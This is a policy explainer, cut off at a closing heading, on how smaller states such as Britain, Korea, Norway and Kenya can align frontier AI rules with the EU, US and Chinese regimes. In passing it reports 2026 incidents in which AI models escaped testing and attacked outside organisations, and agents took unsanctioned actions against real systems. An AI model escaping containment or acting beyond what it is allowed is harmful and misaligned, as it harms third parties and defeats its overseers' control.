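# How smaller states coordinate frontier AI safety rules with larger regulators

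## What a smaller state can and cannot regulate

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer questions, and other firms can build products on top of it. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually approximate it by training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so most governments have to manage the risks of models developed under another country's laws.

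The risks cross borders because a developer fixes most of a model's abilities during training, and every product built on the model inherits them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on one company's choice of training data and safety tuning, but the images can appear in any country the model reaches. Help with biological weapons and cyberattacks spreads the same way.

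In the summer of 2026, some models reached targets in other countries without any customer being involved. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the victims of such escapes included European and Australian targets as well as American ones.

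A smaller state here means a country that hosts no frontier developer, whatever its population or wealth. Much of the literature calls such countries "middle powers". India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates all qualify. France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but their estimated training compute is below the threshold that Schwab and colleagues take from Californian law. A larger regulator is an authority whose rules or decisions apply directly to frontier developers, which in practice means the US federal government, California, New York, China and the European Union. The EU hosts no frontier developer either, but it counts as a larger regulator because its market is big enough for its law to bind American companies.

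### One model, from training to local use

Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a model, tests it for some months and releases it worldwide, and a bank in Nairobi then uses it to answer customers.

During training, legal power lies with the governments that have the company and its computers on their territory. California's law applies as soon as a developer begins a large enough training run (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The EU has less power, but if the model is intended for the EU market, the company must notify the European Commission as soon as it knows that the run will cross the EU's threshold. Kenya has no legal power at this stage, so it cannot inspect the run, see the training data or order a halt.

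Kenya would have a little more power if the computers were there. A state that hosts a large data centre controls the site's land, electricity and permits, and can require the operator to report who rents capacity and for what. But the company would still decide in San Francisco how to build the model, and it could do its next training run elsewhere.

Lawyers disagree about how far regulators' powers extend to testing. California has the clearest claim, since large developers must send its emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of a model. The EU's 2024 AI Act exempts research. After the summer's escapes, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, complained that it does not cover research, testing or development. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied in The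 New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. An unnamed Commission official gave a narrower interpretation in Punto Informatico, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face.

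On either reading, the EU can act only after the damage is done, but a third reading would let it act earlier. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, and the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company does its risk assessment before anything escapes, so if that reading holds, the EU will have authority over laboratories that have not yet released the model in question. No smaller state has comparable authority. If the model had broken into a Kenyan hospital, Kenya could open a criminal case for computer intrusion, but the evidence and the defendants would be in California.

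A smaller state first gains a firm legal basis for regulating a model when the model is released in its market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models treats a model as placed on the market when it first becomes available in the EU, whether through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or another company's product. Kenya's parliament could adopt the same definition, and Schwab and colleagues report that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in their sample.

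Enforcement is the weak part of a smaller state's regulation. A company with no office or assets in the country can ignore a fine or stop selling there. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copies stay on local machines whatever happens to the company.

The developer's home government can also decide who may use a model before a smaller state can act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, on a restricted basis, and that on 12 June the US government issued an export control directive blocking people without US citizenship from using it. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation before it could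 test the model. A smaller state should expect to wait longer than the EU did.

A smaller state has more power over the last stage, deployment. The Nairobi bank has a licence, premises and directors in Kenya, and the regulator that issued the licence can fine it, order it to keep a human in charge of loan decisions or make it switch the system off. In *Global AI Governance* (December 2024), Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argued more generally that firms that deploy models are numerous and local, so a small country needs no foreign help to punish them. Law-abiding deployers also want their rivals held to the same rules, and the regulator competes less with a few rich companies for technical staff. The state can also set conditions as a buyer, since a ministry can write any terms it likes into a contract and refuse to buy if the seller rejects them.

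The argument depends on a varied market of deployers between the developer and the public, and there are fewer of them when a developer sells its own assistant or agent directly to users. In response, the EU in 2026 put AI systems under its central AI Office where the same company provides both the system and the underlying model. Hacker and colleagues also concede that deployers cannot deal with every risk. A bank that restricts what its chatbot does for customers cannot remove the model's knowledge of how to attack a power grid, which someone else can use through another product.

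The rules governments have enacted so far follow this division. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the primary texts of twenty jurisdictions up to 30 July 2026 for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting for general-purpose AI. Sixteen had rules in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were binding. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The sample includes the EU itself, France and Germany, so rules in smaller states alone are probably weaker still. It excludes defence and national security, where governments often keep their instruments secret.

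Schwab and colleagues test the policy analyst Anton Leicht's argument that countries in this position should concentrate on governing how people deploy models, because enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile even for the EU. The long wait for Mythos supports his argument, but the escapes during testing count against it, because deployment rules do not cover a model that nobody has deployed.

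### The larger regulators

A regulator or court can punish a breach of binding law. Soft law consists of guidance, codes and principles that lack legal force, though a company may have strong reasons to follow them. The regimes below mix the two, and their dates matter because several changed during 2026.

The European Union has the widest regime. Its AI Act binds any company, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. These companies must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds a threshold, must also evaluate those models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but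 for models already on the market before that date they apply from 2 August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand information, get access to models for evaluation, order companies to reduce risk, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it can use it to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show by other means that it meets the same obligations.

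The AI Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It strengthened the AI Office and postponed most rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It did not postpone the duties on frontier models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The office has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few.

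California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above a training-compute threshold ten times the EU's. Developers with large revenues have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they break their published commitments. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law does not require an outside audit, but it does require disclosure of whether the developer used one.

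Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and its duties start on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it has two tiers of developer and requires published frameworks, but its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have authority to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The federal government is hostile to both state laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House wants Congress to override them.

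The US federal government relies on voluntary testing. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", under which developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The administration finalised the details by early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who took part. Separately, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI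 to evaluate models before release. The US regime is the hardest for a foreign official to match, because there is no public text to copy. Washington also issues binding orders, as it did with the export directive on Mythos.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, binding since 15 August 2023, cover anyone who provides generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not research that the public cannot use. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures set no training compute threshold. They were not written to protect users abroad, so they give a Kenyan firm that downloads a Chinese model no assurance about how the model will behave in Kenya.

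### Connecting national rules to these regimes

Rule matching means making national rules identical to or compatible with foreign ones. Officials usually call this alignment, but AI researchers use that word for making a model behave as intended. The two have little to do with each other, since a country could copy the AI Act word for word and still have models on its market that don't behave as intended.

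Interoperability is a looser aim. Two jurisdictions' rules may differ, but a company can satisfy both with one body of work, such as a single risk assessment filed in two places. Under recognition, an authority accepts proof of compliance with another jurisdiction's rules as compliance with its own. Korea could recognise a safety file prepared for the EU's AI Office without rewriting its law to resemble the Act.

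Existing frameworks share some requirements that a smaller state could build on. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks, including American state bills, the EU's Code and company commitments, and found that all nine require a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication of the framework. They differ on which models and harms they cover.

### Britain, Korea, Norway and Kenya

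All four countries count as smaller states, and they have little else in common.

Britain is hard to classify because Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to an American parent company. Schwab and colleagues place Britain among the states without a frontier developer. Britain does have expertise. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had €116 million earmarked when Hacker and colleagues wrote, against €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office. Across ten of its own test runs, the institute recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. It can detect such actions, but it has no power to block a model's release.

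Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires larger foreign AI companies to name a local representative on whom the government can serve legal papers. Korea also has domestic companies that train large models, so any duty it places on developers falls on its own industry as well as on American companies.

Norway is outside the EU but belongs by treaty to the European Economic Area, through which EU single-market law becomes Norwegian law after a joint decision and, usually, a Norwegian statute. Norway has no vote when the EU adopts or amends such a law. Norwegian officials therefore have less freedom than South Korean officials to decide what the rules say, but in return the rules have the backing of the EU's AI Office. Norwegian officials must also check both EU and Norwegian law to know when a given duty takes effect in Norway.

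Kenya scored lowest of the twenty jurisdictions on Schwab and colleagues' index of economic, technical and diplomatic weight, at 3.42 against 8.15 for France. A frontier developer would lose little by leaving the Kenyan market, and Kenya has no treaty that would bring in the EU's rules automatically. Its strongest tools are its existing powers over banks, telephone companies and government purchasers. Kenya is also drafting duties on foreign providers, which will test whether a country in its position can regulate companies further up the AI supply chain.

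## Deciding whether to match a larger regulator's rules

A government that wants some control over frontier models can match a larger regulator's rules, write different ones, or pass no law for now and rely on the rules that already bind developers abroad. Korea wrote its own statute. Norway's treaty with the EU largely commits it to matching EU rules. Switzerland and Britain have so far passed no frontier AI law, for different reasons.

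### What matching offers

The simplest argument for matching is that it saves developers work. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice already write a safety framework, test their models, file a report on each model and notify the Commission of serious incidents. If Chile asks for the same documents, the developer can send copies. If Chile wants a different format covering different risks, the developer has to prepare a second set for a market that brings in little money, and may release its model there late or not at all. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) imagines a compliance team that has to prepare five packages because every jurisdiction built its own template. He proposes that regulators agree on what an evaluation report must contain, such as the version of the model, the access the testers had and the hazards they looked for. Each regulator would still decide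 for itself whether the results were good enough.

Complying with different national rules is hardest for small companies. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, an international-law blog, argues that diverging rules make firms hesitate to adopt new AI systems, and that start-ups have the least to spend on compliance. Many of these start-ups will be the smaller state's own firms. A start-up in Santiago that builds a medical assistant on an American model and sells it in Spain has to meet EU rules anyway, so a second set of rules at home raises its costs but not those of its Spanish rivals.

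Matching also closes gaps in oversight. Suppose a model fails in the same way in a hospital in Lyon and one in Geneva. If the failure counts as a serious incident, the developer must report it to the EU's AI Office, but no Swiss authority will hear about it, because Switzerland is one of the ten jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study with no incident-reporting duty of their own. A company can also try out a risky product first in the country with the lightest oversight. Identical duties would remove that incentive.

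Matching the Code also gives a smaller state access to expertise it may lack. Leading AI scientists coordinated the drafting, which took nearly a year, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). A ministry with four people working on AI could not produce anything comparable, but it can use the finished text for free. It may also be able to draw on the AI Office's powers. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal by M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, a research organisation, under which a country keeps its own database of serious incidents, sorts them by the Code's categories of harm and passes them to the AI Office. A well-documented Kenyan incident might then prompt the office to investigate, or even to order the model off the EU market. The office would not have to act, however, and Iradukunda warns that the richer partner in such arrangements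 tends to set the agenda and the methods.

Matching may also give a small country more weight with developers. A company can ignore a demand from one small market more easily than the same demand from a dozen, which is the reasoning behind joint conditions for market access. Even without a formal coalition, a company that has already done the work for the EU saves almost nothing by refusing to send it to Kenya.

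### What matching costs

A country that copies a rule gives up the choice of which harms the rule addresses. The Code's safety chapter deals with large-scale dangers. A health ministry in East Africa may worry more about a model that gives confident but wrong medical advice in Swahili, and the chapter would do little to help with that. Schwab and colleagues cite work by Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji on how little the priorities of African, Asian and Latin American countries count in international AI governance. Okolo and Raji regard national and regional strategies as the most workable remedy, but a government that spends its legislative time copying rules has less left to develop its own strategy. Christoph, who wants EU paperwork to spread, concedes that countries with industrial ambitions in AI may prefer their own system of checks even if it costs more, because running it trains local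 evaluators.

A copied law can also fit the adopting country badly. The AI Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, in which manufacturers show before sale that their products meet set requirements and public authorities police the market afterwards. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that this design protects some values poorly and that countries which copy the Act will copy this weakness too. The copied law would also refer to standards bodies and market inspectors that some countries don't have. Peru went further than most, with two AI laws modeled on the EU's and seventeen more bills, but CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that analysts doubt whether the country has the oversight to make them work.

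The rules that a smaller state might match also keep changing. The AI Omnibus postponed most of the EU's rules on high-risk systems days before they were due to apply, so a country that had copied the Act with its dates would have been stricter than the EU in August 2026. In September, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) advised clients that many of the points that matter most to model providers were still unclear. In the United States, the federal government is trying to overturn the two state laws that a foreign legislature could copy. This kind of uncertainty has already discouraged one attempt at matching. Britain's government had accepted a recommendation to make its copyright rules on AI training at least as competitive as the EU's, but the EU was rewriting its own, and Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, concluded that they were changing too much for Britain to align with them.

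Some rules may not be worth copying even when they are stable. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Anyone can read these frameworks, so copying the requirement into Chilean law would only produce documents that are already available in Chile.

The last burden is staff time, and for a small ministry it may be the largest. Officials have to read long, technical model reports. The AI Office's 125 staff may be too few for this work. If a ministry of five takes it on, its officials may spend a year writing to companies that can ignore them, and will have less time for the banks and hospitals the ministry has power over.

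Most of these objections apply to adopting a foreign statute whole. They are much weaker against adopting a common form for evaluation reports or incident notices, which commits a country to little and takes few people to run.

### Leicht's case for leaving developers alone

Anton Leicht doubts that smaller states should aim rules at frontier developers at all. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that safety advocates outside the United States and China treat their own countries as a means of changing what American and Chinese laboratories do. He expects the reply that the EU's AI Act only sets terms for selling in Europe, and answers that the law in effect regulates development when the market is vital and the terms change how a company builds its model.

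He thinks the lever no longer works. He calls the Code's safety chapter a very effective tool for implementing the Act, but he doubts that the EU will enforce it once it becomes a real burden, because a developer can call on the US administration and use its own economic weight. He is also unsure how much the EU's transparency rules add to California's. He is more pessimistic about treaties, and writes that most powerful decision-makers have never heard of the United Nations campaign for "red lines", uses and capabilities that every country would ban. He credits a paper by two safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, with spelling out what real pressure on Washington would take: a group of smaller states prepared to threaten an ally's critical digital infrastructure. But he thinks no such group would hold together, because each member would gain so much by defecting.

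Leicht also argues that regulating foreign companies through a consumer market works best the first time, when mid-level officials can settle the details before politicians notice. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, became established this way. AI is now a matter for heads of government, and the US government closely watches who regulates its technology companies, so he expects each new attempt to meet resistance sooner.

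He would have smaller states focus on deployment. He expects criminals to use AI against people in rich countries whose governments are slow to prepare, so he wants those governments to build defences against misuse and pay for technology that favours the defender. He also worries that if AI replaces workers, the United States can tax the companies that profit and redistribute the money, but a country that only imports AI will have little to tax. He thinks a smaller state that grows strong enough by pursuing its own interests might still influence development one day.

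Leicht counts it as a serious drawback that American politicians now see AI safety as a European import. That is a problem for a movement seeking influence in Washington, but an official in Seoul or Nairobi can set it aside when deciding whether to match a larger regulator's rules. Leicht's claims about enforcement, timing and scarce staff do apply to that decision.

Hacker and colleagues, who wrote before Leicht, agree with him about where a small country's power lies. They expect firms that deploy models to help with enforcement, because those firms want safer models from their suppliers and want to share liability with them. Governments can give these firms the right to sue. This approach depends on a competitive market, so they advise governments to prioritize preventing market concentration. They also recommend updating existing laws on data protection, health, cars and finance.

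They disagree with Leicht about developers. They argue that a small country cannot make its own law effective abroad, but a coalition of small countries can work through the bodies that write international technical standards. Each national standards body usually has one vote there, and the discussion is technical. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the recognised standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Votes from Kenya or Chile could therefore help shape what an American company does to sell in Europe.

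The proposal has two weak points. First, Leicht believes AI has outgrown quiet settings like technical committees, and one vote per country will matter less if Washington or the large companies start to treat the committees as political. Second, most of the standards now in preparation are not for frontier models. Christoph notes that the European committee in charge is working mainly on high-risk systems, and that the Code fills the gap for general-purpose models. Until someone starts writing standards for frontier models, joining these committees will mostly influence rules for products such as hiring software and medical devices.

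Schwab and colleagues reply to Leicht that the countries in their study have already made the pivot he recommends, since most of the rules those countries have enacted concern procurement, public administration, online platforms and banks. They regard this as deliberate rather than a failed attempt to regulate models. They also think national law could do more about the models themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's has the power to act on what it finds. A parliament could give the others that power without waiting for a treaty. The study covers what the texts require and leaves compliance for later research, so it shows that smaller states chose to regulate deployment but not yet whether that choice works.

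The strongest objection to regulating only deployment is that deployers cannot prevent some harms. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues for a British regulator of frontier models and uses resistance to "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, as his example. A government can impose that requirement on the few companies able to meet it instead of on thousands of firms that cannot. He concedes that a ban in one country does nothing about harms as large as a pandemic that a model helped to start in another. But Britain can keep a chatbot that can be talked into sexual conversations with a child out of its market, whatever the United States thinks.

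His distinction is more useful to an official than the general debate about influence. If the harm comes from use inside the country, a condition on market access can stop it, even a condition on the developer. If the harm starts abroad and crosses the border, no rule a smaller state writes alone will prevent it, and spending on defence will do more.

The proceedings that the Commission reportedly plans against OpenAI and Anthropic would be the first test of Leicht's prediction about enforcement, which he published before the Commission could enforce the Act against model providers. If they end in a fine or an order that the companies obey despite American objections, he was wrong about the EU. A settlement that requires little of the companies, or a case that the Commission drops under pressure from the US government, would support his prediction.

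### Doing nothing and relying on foreign law

Schwab and colleagues found only one relevant instrument in Switzerland, which a Swiss expert they consulted attributed to the country's reliance on the reach of the EU's AI Act. Relying on the EU costs nothing, and Switzerland can change course at any time, but the policy works only if EU rules improve the models that the Swiss use.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules beyond the EU the Brussels effect. It happens when companies find it cheaper to apply EU rules everywhere, or when other governments copy them. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected the first route to be especially likely for large American firms with systems that the EU's AI Act calls high-risk. Later writers are more doubtful. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025)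 describes the effect as less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. CEPA's study found only two governments, Canada's and Brazil's, drafting similar frameworks. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks the Act's influence abroad is better described as "experimentalist governance", in which countries try out their own ways of pursuing a shared aim and learn from one another's results.

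A government that does nothing relies on companies to apply the larger regulator's rules in its market too. Christoph and Iradukunda disagree about whether they will, and Schwab and colleagues summarise both positions. In an essay of April 2026, Christoph compared the AI Act with the GDPR. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store personal data and record consent, and then had no reason to keep weaker systems for other countries. AI is different, he argued, because the model is the expensive part, and a company can train one and sell it everywhere while changing only the accompanying documents. This makes it cheap to give European customers the full risk assessment and others only what their own law requires.

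Iradukunda argued in October 2025 that the Code becomes the worldwide standard for the companies that signed it, because its safety measures apply to the model as a whole and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

Christoph thinks EU requirements could shape practice for frontier models in particular, if the EU specifies them early enough, because the duty to reduce risks may one day force changes to the model itself. How far the EU's Code of Practice helps people in other countries therefore depends partly on which of its duties change the model. The Code, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, requires qualified outside evaluators to test models. If they find a flaw, the repair will probably reach users in every country. Security against theft also protects people everywhere, since a thief who copies the weights has the model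 that everyone uses. Refusals that a company trains into a model apply wherever the model is used, but the company can set the filters and account checks on its own servers country by country. Under the Code, companies report serious incidents to the Commission and to national authorities in the EU, so a government outside the EU receives nothing unless someone chooses to pass the report on.

Iradukunda is probably right about most of the engineering, and Christoph is probably right about the information. The Swiss get a better-tested model, but they don't get the test results or any say in what happens after a failure. This would matter most in a crisis. If the AI Office took a dangerous model off the EU market, the model could stay on sale in Zurich, and Swiss officials would have no powers of their own over the developer.

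This reasoning is based on the text of the Code, and measurement could overturn it. A testing body could send the same few thousand dangerous requests to the same model from accounts in Germany, Switzerland and Kenya and compare how often it refuses. Equal refusal rates would support Iradukunda, and a lower rate in Kenya would show that the company varies its safeguards by country. A small institute could afford to run this test with two partners, but would have to repeat it after each major release.

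Equal rates would not show that the EU was the cause, because California has a law too and companies have their own reasons to make models refuse. It would help to know whether safeguards changed when the Code's duties began, and whether they changed more at the companies that signed the safety chapter than at Meta, which did not. Meta is an imperfect comparison, since the Act binds it anyway. The clearest evidence would come if the Commission ordered a company to reduce a particular risk, because people outside the EU could then check whether the model in their own country changed too. A government can test whether developers will share their paperwork by asking one for the report it gave to Brussels.

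### Britain's postponed bill

Britain has ended up waiting without planning to. Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's programme for Parliament, this had already weakened to a promise to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*.

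The main purpose of the UK's AI safety bill was narrow: to make a November 2023 agreement legally binding, according to Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed to let governments test their frontier models before release. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year, and a draft was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024. Ministers repeated the commitment at London Tech Week in June 2025, but they had not published even a consultation by September, when Kyle was about to leave the post, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. Computer Weekly found that a consultation announced for late autumn had still not appeared the following spring.

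Ministers could defend having no such law on principle, since Britain regulates AI at the point of use, through regulators who know their sectors. Ritchie quotes a government minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, defending that approach. But this was already the policy when Labour made its promise, so it cannot explain why the promise lapsed. In February 2025 unnamed Labour sources told *The Guardian* that ministers were delaying the bill until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, said her committee had asked the science minister whether criticism of Europe by J. D. Vance and Elon Musk lay behind the delay. A year later Davé, whose firm Lewis Silkin advises technology companies, suspected a "Washington effect", in which governments scale back their plans because the United States disapproves of regulation. The evidence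 for this explanation is only anonymous sources and a lawyer's suspicion, though it fits the timing. Public opinion was not an obstacle, since nearly four in five people supported creating a British AI regulator in a YouGov poll cited by City AM.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the same month OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. In September, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that there was still no progress on a bill and that the government had rejected a "kill switch", a power to have a model turned off in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it could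 seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the authorities. The bill had no government support, and private members' bills seldom become law without it.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has a chapter on gaps in British law, including statutory access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on training and internal use, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop. Twelve days later Andy Burnham told senior MPs that AI was at a tipping point and read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He did not bring forward the bill. As of 2 December 2026, British policy was to seek international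 agreement first, through the country's G20 presidency in 2027 and a proposed "Manchester Compact", and to legislate at home afterwards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Britain benefited in some ways from waiting to legislate. A law written in 2024 would have centred on tests before release, but the incidents of 2026 happened earlier in development, while companies were still testing their models in-house. Parliament can now write a bill that covers training and containment. The institute also kept its good relations with the companies. It had access to Anthropic's Mythos model to study the model's dangerous capabilities, while the EU's cybersecurity agency spent months negotiating for access. Some in Britain fear that a regulator would make companies more guarded with the institute. Ritchie takes this worry seriously.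 He proposes separating the two bodies and limiting what they may tell each other, as he says Britain did in finance decades ago. The institute's access may also come more from its skill and money than from the absence of a law. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of its American counterpart at about an eighth of the British one.

If the delay was meant to win favour in Washington, there is little sign that it worked. The American export directive of June 2026 shut out British users along with other foreigners, and Ritchie writes that the British government had no say and no recourse.

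The disadvantages of waiting are easier to identify. The institute still cannot make a company submit or change a model, and Ritchie compares it to an excellent fire alarm in a building without sprinklers. When the models escaped in the summer, the Commission could use its new powers to demand information from the companies, while Britain had to rely on their goodwill. Britain was also giving up more by waiting than most smaller states would, because a British legal duty could have bound Google DeepMind in Britain.

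The new plan could make the wait much longer. Burnham hopes that leaders will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, so a bill that follows it would reach Parliament more than three years after the manifesto. The G20 works by consensus, and President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Meanwhile, Britain will be asking other governments for prompt incident reports and independent checks on developers. Both are aims in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and both are on the committee's list of gaps.

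### Questions to answer before choosing

The questions below are best answered for one proposed duty at a time, because a country need not take the same approach to all of them. It might match the EU on incident reports, write its own rules for hospitals and wait before setting duties for developers.

1. Whom would the duty bind, and could a court here make them comply? If the answer is a local bank, the country can write the rule that suits it. If it is a company with no office or assets in the country, matching a regulator that can reach the company is usually the only version with any force.

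2. Does the harm come from use inside the country? If so, a condition on sale or deployment can prevent it. If it would arrive from abroad, the money may do more good in hospitals' computer security than in a statute.

3. What do residents already get from foreign law? Safer models may come free of charge. Test results, incident reports and a right to complain do not, so a state that relies on foreign law should at least try to obtain the first two by agreement.

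4. How settled is the foreign rule? An official should check for amendments in the past year, pending court challenges and duties that have not yet begun. A shared reporting form will survive a change in the underlying law better than a copied statute.

5. Who will read what companies send? The proposal should name the posts and the budget. If there are none, a duty to file reports should wait until there are, or the ministry should arrange for a partner to read them.

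6. What would a different rule achieve that the foreign one does not? Better protection in a local language or training for local evaluators may justify a second set of paperwork. A wish to have a national law on the books does not.

7. What would end the wait? Britain's ministers named dates and let them pass. A government that chooses to wait should publish the event that will make it act, such as the outcome of the Commission's first case or a serious incident at home, and a date on which it will report to parliament if nothing has happened. It should also list what it can do meanwhile under the powers that its bank, health and telecoms regulators already hold.

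## Choosing which regulators and partners to work with

Once a ministry knows which duties it wants, it has to decide whose officials to work with on them. It can turn to the US federal government, to the American states that have passed frontier laws, to the EU, to other smaller states, or to several of these at once. Roughly, the choices compare like this:

| Partner | What it offers | What it asks | How stable it is |
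|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Influence over who gets chips and new models; expert testers | Support for light regulation and for keeping technology from rivals | Low. Policy changes by order, and part of it is secret |
| California, New York, Illinois | Public safety frameworks and, from 2028, audit summaries | Nothing | Doubtful while Washington tries to override state law |
| European Union | Published rules that the Commission can enforce against developers | Acceptance of rules on which the partner has no vote | Fairly high. Amendments are public and take months |
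| A group of smaller states | Shared testers and a larger market to bargain with | Money, staff and loyalty under pressure | Untested |
| Several at once | Some of each | Staff time and a consistent position | Depends on how far the partners tolerate each other |

### What Washington offers

The US government influences the supply of advanced chips and the newest models, which nearly every smaller state wants. Its main partnership in this field is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to protect the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chip factories to ports and power stations. Representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed the founding declaration, according to VOA (2026). Pax Silica had twenty-four members by late June 2026, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

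Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, described its purpose in a talk published as Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*. He said that to win the AI race, the United States must, among other things, make American-led systems "the global default". The initiative's partners are therefore also customers for those systems.

Members can expect less money than the announcements suggest. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain*, 2026). In August the department invited bids for a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. It described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed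 total funding of $0.

Pax Silica membership did not protect access to models either, since the June export directive on Anthropic's models made no exception for citizens of member countries. At a Pax Silica event later that month, Helberg said Washington had managed releases carefully so that friends and partners would not be attacked. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible, and that the coalition was "built exactly on that understanding".

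### The San Francisco Declaration

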